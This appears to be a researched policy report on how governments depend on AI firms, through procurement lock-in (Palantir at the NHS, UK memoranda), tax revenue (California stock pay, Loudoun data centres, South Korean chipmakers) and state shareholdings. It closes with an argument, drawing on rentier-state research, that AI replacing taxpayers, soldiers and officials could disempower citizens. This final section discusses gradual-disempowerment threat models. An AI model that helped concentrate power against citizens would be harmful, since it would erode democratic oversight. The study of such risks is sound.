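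Agencies do sometimes stop using a supplier's tool. Veterans Affairs retired an AI tool for suicide prevention in January 2023 because it didn't improve on existing methods enough to justify its cost. The department still had those methods, which made the decision much easier. But it didn't record what it had learned, even though it was buying other tools for the same purpose. None of the four agencies was systematically recording such lessons, and all accepted GAO's recommendation to start.

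The loss of staff who know how to do the work without AI is the hardest step to document. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed for the study said they had trouble getting access to data scientists and software engineers, whom they need to judge a supplier's proposal. FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* pointed out that OneGov arrived while the Trump administration was cutting the federal workforce. These facts make the step plausible, but they do not show that any agency kept an AI product because nobody remembered how to work without it.

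Other countries' figures have similar limits. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023 and found that 37% were using AI, usually for only one or two purposes. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collected 200 examples of government AI for a 2025 report. Neither source shows how many services would stop if one supplier withdrew.

### Britain's memoranda with AI developers

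The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with several AI developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. These are statements of intent that bind neither side and include no purchases. The OpenAI memorandum covers possible uses of AI in areas such as justice and education, as well as investment in data centres. Google's cloud business separately agreed with the government in July 2025 to help train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital skills by 2030.

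A memorandum of understanding doesn't by itself tie a government to an AI company, because the government can leave without paying a penalty. But it lets the company learn what officials want before a tender begins. Training officials on the company's tools may have a stronger effect, because people tend to prefer the tools they learned on.

Following the agreement with Anthropic, the government chose the company in January 2026 to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, its main public website, starting with advice for jobseekers. Anthropic said its engineers would work alongside civil servants so that the government could maintain the system itself. If that works, officials will have the knowledge they need to change supplier later. The government could test this by running the assistant on another developer's model before the public comes to rely on it.

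### Palantir and the National Health Service

Palantir, which also supplies the Pentagon's Maven platform, began working for the National Health Service (NHS) in 2020 with a £1 contract to help manage the Covid pandemic. A £23 million contract for Covid data followed. In 2023 Palantir received £25 million, without competition, to move its existing NHS projects to a planned new system, according to Computing's *'Stitch-up'*. That November a group of companies led by Palantir won a contract worth up to £330 million over as much as seven years for the new system, the Federated Data Platform.

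The platform combines hospital records from separate systems, and staff use its applications to plan operations, manage waiting lists and discharge patients. NHS England, which runs the service nationally, held a competition for the main contract and says in its *Contract explainer* that its commitment to the supplier is incremental. It could have ended the deal in early 2027.

*Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on how the UK government spends £26 billion a year on digital technology, called Palantir's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness". The committee's MPs also asked for a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026 and regular new competitions for large contracts, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*.

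British ministers decided that removing Palantir from the NHS would be "too disruptive", the Financial Times reported in the autumn. On 16 November the government said it would extend Palantir's NHS contract until March 2029 and then award a new one. James Frith, the responsible minister, called the extension "a bridge, not the final destination", according to UA.News' *Britain extends Palantir’s NHS contract until 2029*.

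The platform's quality probably does not explain this decision. NHS England credits its discharge tool with a 15% fall in delayed discharges, but the Health Foundation, a think tank, found no noticeable improvement compared with hospitals that did not use it. The official statistics regulator said in July that NHS England lacked the evidence to attribute such gains to the platform. The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* reports these findings, along with Palantir's claim that its software is helping to deliver 99,000 more operations. The government's projects authority now puts the programme's lifetime cost at £1.1 billion and its benefits at £808 million, according to TechRadar's *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS’s fragmented governance problem?*.

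If ministers accept those figures, their decision looks like lock-in. But the disruption would be very uneven. Of the 139 hospital trusts that NHS England counted as "live" in June, 52 had not used any of the platform's applications and could presumably lose it without much trouble. The risk is to the other 87, some of which now use it to schedule surgery.

The contract also makes it harder to change supplier. TechRadar's *'NHS users report that it is awful to use'* quotes Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, as saying ahead of a Westminster debate that the NHS will keep no software or intellectual property when its subscription ends. The NHS would still have its patient data, but a new supplier would have to rebuild the applications.

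The timetable leaves little room for that. The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reported that the government plans to open the new competition in the second half of 2027 and expects it to take about 18 months. On that schedule, if the competition starts later than September, Palantir's contract will run out before the government has chosen a winner. Even a July start would leave only about two months to move dozens of hospitals. The campaign group Foxglove says that the contract obliges Palantir to support a handover for up to 24 months, so patients need not lose the service, but the handover might then last until 2031. Frith has not said whether Palantir may bid for the new contract. If it can, it will be the only bidder that does not have to include the cost of migration in its price.

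Other public bodies have left Palantir with less trouble. In 2022 the company offered its software free to help house Ukrainian refugees, and within two years the price had risen to more than £10 million. The housing ministry then built its own replacement, which it says has saved millions of pounds. London's police had a contract worth less than £500,000 and wanted to sign another for £50 million, but the mayor blocked it because the police had not followed competition rules. The two contracts may have covered very different amounts of work, so the hundredfold rise may not be simply a price increase. Both cases come from *Palantir's UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals* (Dark, 2026). Dark campaigns against the company's NHS contract.

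The refugee scheme was one programme in one ministry, with staff who could write software, whereas the NHS contract covers up to 240 organisations. Britain's electricity grid operator is the extreme case. It reportedly gave Palantir a contract without competition because its critical processes relied too heavily on the company. *One end date is not an exit*, by the blogger europeanpowell, repeats this account at third hand from the Financial Times, so it needs confirmation.

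### Leaving American software

Palantir's critics in Britain object to it partly because it is American, and Washington may restrict an American supplier's exports or demand its data. For the same reason, European governments have begun to replace some American products, and they have had the most success with ordinary office software.

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has gone further than most in moving away from Microsoft. In October 2025 it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email system to open-source programs, whose code anyone may use and change. It has also replaced Microsoft Office with the free LibreOffice on most of its computers. The state expected to save about €15 million in licence fees in 2026, after a one-off cost of €9 million. On those figures, the move would pay for itself in a little over seven months, far sooner than in the illustrative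 example.

Office software is relatively easy to replace because free alternatives have existed for decades and documents can move between them. France has made a harder switch, replacing Palantir's software in its intelligence agencies with a product from the French company ChapsVision. This shows that a European substitute for a data platform can exist, at least for a state willing to support one.

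Neither move does much about cloud computing, where governments still have few European suppliers. An office that drops Microsoft Word may still keep its data with Amazon and send its questions to an American model. Governments could run open-weight models or pay for domestic ones, but they would also need chips and data centres to run them.

### Hurricane forecasts

Relying on an AI firm can also bring a clear public benefit. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks one from Google DeepMind among its best tools. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day of reliable warning gives officials more time to decide whom to evacuate.

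The gain has continued in actual use. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). It predicted storm strength about as well as the center did. These results are more convincing than the claims for the NHS platform, because anyone can later check the forecasts against the paths the storms took.

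If Google withdrew the model tomorrow, the center could still issue forecasts the same day. Its forecasters compare several models and make the final judgement themselves, and public agencies in the United States and Europe run their own models. The forecasts would be less accurate until another model caught up, and more people might die as a result. DeepMind has described its method in *Nature*, and much of the weather data used to train such models is public, so a capable rival or a public agency could build on both.

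Google also needs the government, because a forecast has to start from current observations, and public satellites, aircraft and weather stations supply most of them. The center's position would be much weaker if Congress decided that Google's success made the public models unnecessary and stopped paying for them. Rebuilding those models and the teams that run them could take years.

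## How much public revenue comes from AI firms?

Governments receive money from AI firms in five main ways, and each often benefits a different level of government. Tax agencies rarely report AI firms as a separate group, so most available figures cover all technology companies, chipmakers or data centres.

| Route | What the government taxes or owns | Main recipients | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
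| Stock pay | Shares given to employees | National governments, and states with an income tax, such as California | Lower share prices, or employees moving away |
| Capital gains | Investors' profits on shares they sell | The same governments | Lower share prices, or investors waiting to sell |
| Corporate profits | A company's taxable profit | Mostly national governments, such as South Korea's | Weak sales, deductions and tax credits |
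| Data centre property | Buildings and the computers in them | Counties and cities, such as Loudoun County in Virginia | Ageing equipment, or fewer new data centres |
| State shareholdings and payments | Shares in a company, or a cut of its sales | National governments, such as that of the United States | Lower share prices, or fewer sales |

### Stock pay in California

California has some of the most detailed figures. Since 2023 the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, has estimated how much income tax comes from the shares that technology companies give their staff. Many of these shares begin as restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares in instalments. When an instalment vests, the employee owns the shares, and the state taxes their value on that day as ordinary wages. The employer typically sells some of the shares to pay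 the tax.

Suppose 100 shares vest at $200 each and the state takes 10%. The employee has earned $20,000 and the state receives $2,000. If the price had been $100, the state would have received only $1,000 for the same work. An employee who keeps the shares and later sells them at a higher price also owes tax on the capital gain.

The office estimates the total from companies' financial reports. It has to assume how many of each company's employees live in California and how the withheld tax is split between the state and federal governments. In December 2026 it estimated that stock pay accounted for 13% of the income tax that California employers withheld that year, up from about 5% in 2021, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic IPO delivers US$1 billion income tax boost to California* (2026). A year earlier it had estimated the share at about 10%, or roughly $10 billion a year. If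 total withholding has grown by about 5% since then, 13% would be nearly $14 billion, or about 4% of the state's $352 billion budget.

Comparing estimates from different years can be misleading. The office's first estimate covered only Apple, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which accounted for just over 6% of withholding in 2023. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Tech is growing as a source of California tax revenue* (2024) reported that Chas Alamo, the analyst who made the estimate, said at the time that counting every large technology company might raise the figure to 10%. Much of the apparent rise to 10% in the later estimates may therefore come from counting more companies.

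That list is also a poor match for the AI industry. According to CalMatters, the 12 companies in the 2025 analysis were Apple, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom, Meta, Intel, Cisco, AMD, Intuit, PayPal, Applied Materials and Qualcomm. Google and Meta train leading AI models, and several of the others make AI chips, but PayPal processes payments and Intuit sells tax and accounting software. OpenAI and Anthropic were missing because they were private and did not publish the reports that Alamo uses. The 13% therefore measures California's reliance on large technology companies, and only part of it comes from AI.

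In another respect, the estimate may be too low. The rest of the state's withholding was growing by about 8% a year in late 2025, although employment was flat and total pay was rising by only about 2%. The office suspects the stock market explains much of the difference, perhaps in ways its data do not capture.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 raised about $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO delivers tax jackpot*. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that the listing brought California $1 billion in income tax. That is half the deficit projected for the state's next budget year, but less than 0.5% of its annual budget, and most of it will not recur. New York City, which has its own income tax, received $60 million.

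The sum is small for a company as large as Anthropic. Facebook's 2012 listing brought California about $1.3 billion when Facebook was worth roughly $104 billion, according to RTTNews' *California Poised For Tax Windfall From SpaceX, OpenAI And Anthropic IPOs* (2026). That was about 1.25% of Facebook's value. If Anthropic was worth the $2 trillion it was reportedly aiming for in September, the state received about 0.05% of Anthropic's value.

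Share-based pay has changed since 2012. Private companies once commonly gave employees shares that vested only when the company listed, so the tax on several years of pay fell due at once. Many start-up employees now receive their shares earlier, or sell some to investors before the listing, and pay the tax then. SpaceX's listing earlier in 2026 produced less one-time revenue for this reason. A state expecting a huge payment when a company lists may therefore have collected much of the money already.

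### If share prices halved

Stock pay makes up 13% of California's withholding, or nearly $14 billion a year by one estimate. If technology companies' share prices halved and nothing else changed, the state would lose 6.5% of its withholding, or about $7 billion a year. Withholding brings in about 70% of the state's income tax, so the loss would be roughly 4.5% of income tax revenue. Companies might later give employees more shares to offset the lower price, which would restore some of the tax, but they might also cut jobs.

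Capital gains would probably fall much further than share prices. An investor who bought a share at $60 and sells it at $100 has a taxable gain of $40. If the price halves to $50 before the sale, the investor has a loss and the state collects nothing. Californians' capital gains fell 62%, from $349 billion in 2021 to $131 billion in 2023, after the stock market fell just over 20%.

Capital gains in California had recovered to $287 billion by 2025, the second-highest total ever, according to the California Department of Finance's *Revenue Estimates* (2026). If the state collected 10% of that, it would have received about $29 billion, twice as much as from stock pay. In May 2026 the department raised its revenue forecast for a three-year period by $16.8 billion. Capital gains and related income accounted for $13.5 billion of the increase, and stock pay for $2.2 billion. Capital gains include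 profits on property and on companies unconnected with AI, so nobody can say exactly how much of the tax depends on AI firms.

California gains less from taxing corporate profits. In the same revision, the department cut its forecast for corporation tax by $1.6 billion, excluding an optional tax that business owners pay in place of income tax. Under the state's normal rules, a corporation with enough tax credits can reduce its bill to $800. A temporary limit on those credits expires at the end of 2026, and the governor proposed a milder permanent one in May. The AI boom has therefore added to state revenue mainly through the people technology companies pay and make rich. The top 1% of earners pay nearly half of California's income tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI stock gains boost California revenue by $11 billion* (2025).

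### The November 2026 warning

In November 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office warned that California would face deficits of more than $30 billion a year if the stock market peaked at the end of 2026 and crashed in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026). The office's main forecast is for a deficit of only $2 billion in the 2027–28 budget year. Riquelmy's *California advised to watch for stock market bust when budgeting* reports that this deficit would grow to about $15 billion the following year and almost $20 billion by 2030–31. In the crash scenario, it would be around $35 billion in each of those three years.

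A crash would thus add about $15 billion to $20 billion a year to the state's shortfall. The rest would exist anyway, because the state has committed to more spending than its taxes support. The main forecast assumes that the market will cool gradually, so a crash would cost the state more than this when compared with a continuing boom.

Extra revenue in good years does little to close the budget gap. The office expects $11 billion more revenue than the state predicted in June, but the constitution requires about $4 billion to go to schools and community colleges and another $9 billion to go into reserves, according to CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*. Together, these requirements exceed the new revenue. The school formula also reduces the effect of a fall in revenue on the rest of the budget, since required school spending drops by about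 40 cents for each dollar lost, but the schools then bear part of the loss.

The timing makes a crash harder to manage. Ann Hollingshead, an analyst at the office, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *California’s budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn* (2026) that lawmakers plan as much as 18 months ahead, but a market can collapse within days. The state also has about $30 billion of debt from closing earlier deficits.

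After earlier booms, California's main tax revenues fell by 18% in 2001–02, 17% in 2008–09 and 21% in 2022–23, according to an early 2026 post by the Legislative Analyst's Office. In May, the office's report *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) said a repeat of the dot-com bust, when internet shares collapsed after 2000, could cause a $100 billion revenue shortfall.

California's Legislative Analyst's Office has described the danger of a market crash better than it has predicted the timing. It was already calling the market overheated in November 2025, when its report *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025) forecast deficits of about $35 billion a year from 2027–28 even without a crash. Share prices kept rising, and higher revenue and spending cuts have since roughly halved the forecast deficits. The office thinks a longer boom makes a sudden fall more likely, which is reasonable but does not help lawmakers predict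 when it will happen.

### Loudoun County's data centres

Loudoun County, a suburban county near Washington, D.C., relies much more heavily on technology companies than California does. Its data centres, of which there are about 250, were due to bring in about $1.2 billion in 2026. They produce almost 40% of the county's tax revenue, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026), and make up 71% of its business property, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun supervisors to discuss possible data center moratorium Tuesday* reported that one county supervisor put their share of the county's revenue at about half.

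Most of this money comes from taxing the computers. Loudoun charges $4.15 a year for every $100 of data centre equipment, but only $0.805 for every $100 of land and buildings. Servers lose value quickly, however. If their taxable value falls by a fifth each year, owners must replace about a fifth of that value every year to keep the county's revenue steady. Loudoun has relied partly on approving new data centres to maintain this revenue, but many residents now oppose them.

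The county has used the money to build schools and reduce other taxes. Its tax rate on homes has fallen by 48 cents per $100 in 13 years, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. That saves the owner of a $700,000 house $3,360 a year. A retired teacher told Marketplace she would gladly pay up to $1,500 more a year to stop the data centres, which is less than half of what restoring the old rate would cost on such a house.

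Loudoun is unusual, but neighbouring Prince William County also relies heavily on data centres. Its officials expected them to provide $549.7 million, or about 28% of the general fund's tax revenue, in the 2027 budget year (Potomac Local News, 2026). Both counties' totals include data centres that store ordinary websites and company records, and Loudoun already had 29 data centres by 2007, long before the AI boom. A collapse in AI spending would therefore not remove all of this revenue. Owners would probably first cut back on new servers, the equipment the county taxes most heavily.

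### South Korea's chipmakers

A national government can become just as exposed through company profits. South Korea expects to collect a record 478.6 trillion won (about $354 billion) in tax in 2026, 88.4 trillion won more than it assumed in its original budget, according to The Korea Times' *Tax revenue estimated to hit record high in 2026 on chip boom* (2026). Corporate tax should bring in 136.4 trillion won, up 51.8 trillion from 2025. The main cause is a boom at Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which make memory chips for AI data centres as well as for phones and computers. Forecasters expect the two companies' combined operating profit to reach 638 trillion won, seven times the 91 trillion won they made in 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026).

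*Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the two companies paid 11.2 trillion won in corporate tax in the first half of 2026. This equalled only about 4% of the 274 trillion won the government collected in taxes of all kinds from January to July. But companies pay much of their tax months after they earn the profit, and the treasury had not yet received most of the tax from the boom.

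The finance ministry expects corporate tax to rise to 216.7 trillion won in 2027 and overtake personal income tax for the first time since 2012. If the chipmakers account for most of the rise since 2025, they would be paying over 66 trillion won a year more than they did in 2025. Taxes on their employees' bonuses and on trading in their shares bring in further revenue.

Revenue can fall as fast as it rises. South Korea's corporate tax receipts dropped from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024, when the chip market slumped, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (2026). The delay in payment gives the ministry some warning, since profits fall before tax receipts do. California has less time to react, because a lower share price reduces the tax withheld the next time employees' shares vest. South Korea plans to save part of its windfall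 in a new reserve fund.

### Tax breaks for data centres

Governments also give up revenue to attract AI firms. Virginia exempts data centres from its sales tax on computers and software, which saved the companies an average of $811.5 million a year from 2021 to 2025. State auditors estimate that the business attracted by the exemption generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for each dollar forgone, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The estimate excludes local taxes, such as Loudoun's $1.2 billion, although counties collect most of the return on the exemption the state pays for.

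The result depends on how many data centres would have come to Virginia anyway. According to Heckt, in *JLARC*, the auditors now assume that the exemption was responsible for about half of the industry's activity, down from 90% to 100% in their earlier reports. WTVR's *Virginia lawmakers begin data center tax exemption review* reports that legislative staff conservatively estimate the whole industry paid $1.7 billion in state taxes and $3.6 billion in local taxes over five years. If those five years match the auditors' period, when the exemption cost about $4.06 billion, the combined return is as follows.

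| Share of activity due to the exemption | State and local taxes it brought in | Return per dollar forgone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.65 billion | $0.65 |
| 77% | $4.1 billion | $1.00 |
| 100% | $5.3 billion | $1.31 |

The exemption pays for itself only if more than three quarters of the industry would have stayed away without it. Heckt gives a higher cost of $4.5 billion, which would raise that threshold to 85%. The state treasury, taken alone, loses money under any of these assumptions. The auditors' lower estimate of the exemption's influence seems sensible, because companies now worry more about finding electricity and local support than about sales tax.

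The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (2026) objects to calling such exemptions subsidies, because states often exempt equipment that businesses use to produce something else. That is a fair point about tax design, but the exemption still cost Virginia $1.9 billion in revenue in the 2025 budget year, according to WTVR. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the state introduced a tax on data centres' electricity use in June 2026 but kept the exemption. A legislative committee must recommend further ways to raise revenue from the industry by 15 December.

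In 2026, 28 of the 38 states that offer data centres a tax incentive considered cutting or ending it, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). The watchdog group Good Jobs First found that 14 states do not disclose what their tax breaks cost, according to News From The States' *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Without those figures, voters in these states can't judge whether the breaks are worth the money.

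India has made a much longer commitment by announcing a 20-year tax holiday, until 2047, for foreign cloud providers and data centre operators. The World Bank (2026) cites this in its *World Development Report*, along with Uzbekistan's tax exemptions and cheap electricity for data centres, and warns of a "race to the bottom" in which countries keep undercutting one another. India may still gain construction work, wages and computing capacity, and it loses no tax revenue on a data centre that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. But a government that grants such a holiday can come to depend on the investment without receiving much tax from it, and future governments will inherit the terms.

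### The US government as shareholder

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share. It paid with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. The government took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority control of its chip factories. Intel had suspended its dividend in 2024, so the shares brought in no regular income at the time of the deal. The government holds about 433 million shares, so each $10 change in the share price changes the value of its stake by about $4.3 billion.

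The government has also sought a share of sales. That same month Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in exchange for export licences. The arrangement had a legal weakness because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to China if the government received 25%. The administration turned this share into an import tariff in January 2026. The chips are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China, so the government can collect the tariff when they enter the country.

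Nvidia said in late February 2026 that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in. By early December, Congress was moving towards tougher curbs on chip sales, which could further reduce income from these sales.

Both arrangements give the government a financial interest in decisions it is supposed to make on other grounds, such as which chips companies may export, which imports face tariffs and which factories receive grants. If a tariff on foreign chips raised Intel's value by $20 billion, the government's shares would gain about $2 billion, while Intel's competitors and customers bore much of the cost. Corporate tax already gives the government a share of every company's profits, but at the same rate for Intel and its American rivals, whereas a shareholding in Intel makes it profitable to favour Intel. The government's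 promise to vote with Intel's board limits its control over management but does not remove this incentive.

Supporters of the Intel deal can reply that taxpayers were already paying for the factories and now stand to share in any profit. That is a good argument for taking shares in return for a grant, but it would be more convincing if the officials who managed the shares had no say over Intel's competitors.

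The conflict is more direct with chip sales to China, because the government earns money only by allowing exports it might otherwise block for security reasons. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s, the 25% tariff would bring in $2.5 billion. That is about 0.05% of federal revenue, which exceeds $5 trillion a year, so the revenue alone is little reason to approve a dangerous sale. The payment could still influence the decision by giving officials a visible success to announce and by encouraging companies to offer money when they want a restriction lifted.

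## Does a state funded by AI need its citizens less?

Most governments get most of their revenue from taxes on their people's work and spending, so they have a financial interest in keeping people healthy, educated and employed. That interest would shrink if AI firms supplied the money instead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could lose their influence over the state without any coup, as AI takes over the work that made them necessary. Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* makes a narrower economic argument, which he and Rudolf Laine expanded into a series of essays in 2025. Research on oil-rich states partly supports these warnings, but mostly for countries that were not yet democracies when they began receiving oil money.

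### Taxes, soldiers and officials

The argument starts from the work of Charles Tilly, a sociologist who studied how European states formed. Rulers needed money and men for their wars, and the people who provided these could ask for something in return. Parliaments gained power partly through this bargaining over taxes. Rulers also needed officials to collect the money, and those officials could delay or refuse orders.

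Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani described the opposite case in *The Rentier State* (1987), a book they edited on the Arab world. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource or another outside source rather than from taxing its people's work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) quotes Beblawi's definition, under which the income comes from foreigners, goes directly to the state, and is produced with the help of only a few people. Luciani argued that people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say in how the government spends its money.

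The government of nineteenth-century Peru earned money from guano, bird droppings exported as fertiliser. It abolished a regressive tax in 1855 and borrowed heavily. According to the sociologist Miguel Centeno, the guano money let the state survive with hardly any contact with its own society. The poor were probably glad to lose the tax, so a government that needs its people less does not always treat them worse at first.

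Revenue from oil and guano replaced only citizens' taxes, and governments still had to recruit soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could replace all three, with taxes on AI profits in place of taxes on wages, autonomous weapons in place of troops, and software in place of officials. In an early sign of this, about 20 people using Maven did the work of more than 2,000 in US Army exercises. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on protesters, and a government that needed fewer soldiers would have less reason to fear a refusal.

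Drago assumes that developers will build artificial general intelligence, a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". He puts the chance of this within 20 years at more than 90%. The argument is weaker without that assumption, but part of it still holds. A government that gets 30% of its money from AI firms needs its other taxpayers less than one that gets 5%, although it still relies on them for the remaining 70%.

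### What a government gains by spending on its people

The argument fits into a short formula. For any spending on citizens, such as a school or a clinic:

government's net gain = t × ΔY + V + C + S − K

ΔY is the extra output that the spending makes possible, t is the share of that output the government collects in tax, and K is the cost. V is votes and other political support. C is compliance, meaning people's willingness to obey the law without force, and S is their service as soldiers and officials.

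Suppose a training course costs $10,000 per person and the government takes 30% of any extra earnings for the next 20 years. If we ignore interest and inflation, the course pays for itself only in the first of these cases.

| Rise in yearly earnings | Extra tax over 20 years | Value of V + C + S needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $18,000 | None |
| $1,500 | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

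If AI did most jobs better than people could, training a person would add little to economic output, and ΔY would fall towards zero. AI could also reduce S by replacing soldiers and officials, and reduce C by making surveillance so cheap that the government no longer needed people's goodwill. AI would not abolish elections, so V might remain, and V alone could justify the spending.

Pensioners are the best evidence that a state could still provide well for citizens it needs less. They produce little taxable output and do not serve in armies, yet democracies spend a great deal on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. But most workers expect to retire and support this spending partly for their own sake. Nobody knows whether a political system would be as generous if most voters had no prospect of paid work.

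An election restrains a government only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers refuse to keep a defeated leader in office. If machines replaced those officials and soldiers, votes could lose some of their force without any change in the law. This is why Kulveit and colleagues worry more about losses of influence that reinforce one another than about any single loss.

Economists have also worked out how far taxes on work could fall. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise from labour as a share of GDP:

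(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital owners' share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when capital owners receive 40% of all income, and falls to 18% when they receive 80%.

A government in that position would have to tax something else. If it taxed consumption, everyone who bought anything would still be a taxpayer, including people living on state benefits. If it taxed the profits of a few AI firms instead, it would look much more like a rentier state.

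### Oil and democracy

Ross ran one of the first large statistical tests of the theory of the rentier state. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he scored how democratic each was from 0 to 10 and checked whether oil exports predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of rich countries), and the country's earlier score.

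Each additional percentage point of GDP in oil exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. At the 1995 level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports equalled about 45% of GDP, the score would be roughly 1.5 points lower. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because most farm income goes to the many people who work in farming, not to the state.

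The effect was much smaller in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year, Ross's model predicts that a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points. With an average income of $8,000, the predicted fall is only 0.16 points. The United States is far richer than that, so on these estimates an AI windfall would barely affect its democracy. But the model covers money from oil, which did not take over most people's jobs, whereas AI might.

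Ross also tested whether taxation explained the result. Countries that raised 10 percentage points more of their revenue from ordinary taxes scored about 0.2 points higher. Including taxes in the model reduced the effect of oil by 17%, so taxation seems to explain only a small part of it. The link between taxes and scores disappeared when he allowed two or three years for taxes to take effect instead of one.

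Another reason his tax measure is a poor guide to AI is that it counts taxes on company profits together with taxes on wages and sales. A state funded almost entirely by AI firms' corporate tax would therefore look like one that taxed its people, although the worry about AI is that the two are different.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the oil findings in 2011. They argued that we learn little from comparing Kuwait with Denmark, because the two differ in many ways besides oil. They instead compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no tendency for oil or minerals to promote dictatorship. Ross had already reported in a footnote to his paper that the effects of oil and minerals were no longer statistically significant when he used a method that removes fixed differences between countries.

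Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The big oil change*. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the oil income until governments took control of it in the 1970s. Lall (2017) supported this conclusion after filling gaps in the data with statistical estimates.

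Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent studied 61 oil producers and found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy. They left out Norway, Britain and the United States because these were already democracies.

Andersen and Ross have the better explanation, since a government can live on oil income only if it receives that income. The same condition applies to AI. If AI firms keep most of their profits, the government still has to tax everyone else, however large the firms become. A government that taxed those profits heavily could help people who had lost their jobs, but it would also depend less on its citizens.

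### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway's oil exports equalled about 13% of its GDP in 1995. On Ross's main estimate, that should have lowered its democracy score by nearly half a point, before counting the benefit of higher incomes. Norway remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. It put much of the money into a public fund, which was worth more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 per person.

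Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, more than 60 years before it found its large oil fields. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden says it also already had capable officials, working courts and a press that scrutinised them. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who looked at a wider set of cases, similarly argued that states dependent on the same export come to resemble one another unless they built strong institutions before the export began.

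One reader of the essays on the intelligence curse objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove anything. That is fair, but Masi and Ricciuti found a similar pattern in a 2019 statistical study. Most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. Both were very poor around 1970, each had the same ruler for decades, and each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The oil money clearly did not determine how the rulers treated their people.

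Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers spend on schools and hospitals to win support when they fear a revolt, and keep the money when they feel safe. In the formula, this fear raises the value of compliance and support even where nobody can vote the government out. Drago and Laine counter that AI could remove the fear, because cheap drones and constant surveillance would make a revolt much harder.

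Irwin and colleagues overlook this variation when they write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The danger in a rentier state is that people's welfare depends on what the ruler happens to want or fear, which can be true even in a prosperous country.

### What people do when the government taxes them

Field studies can isolate the effect of taxation better than comparisons between countries can. Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The government sent collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods among 356 in the study. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%.

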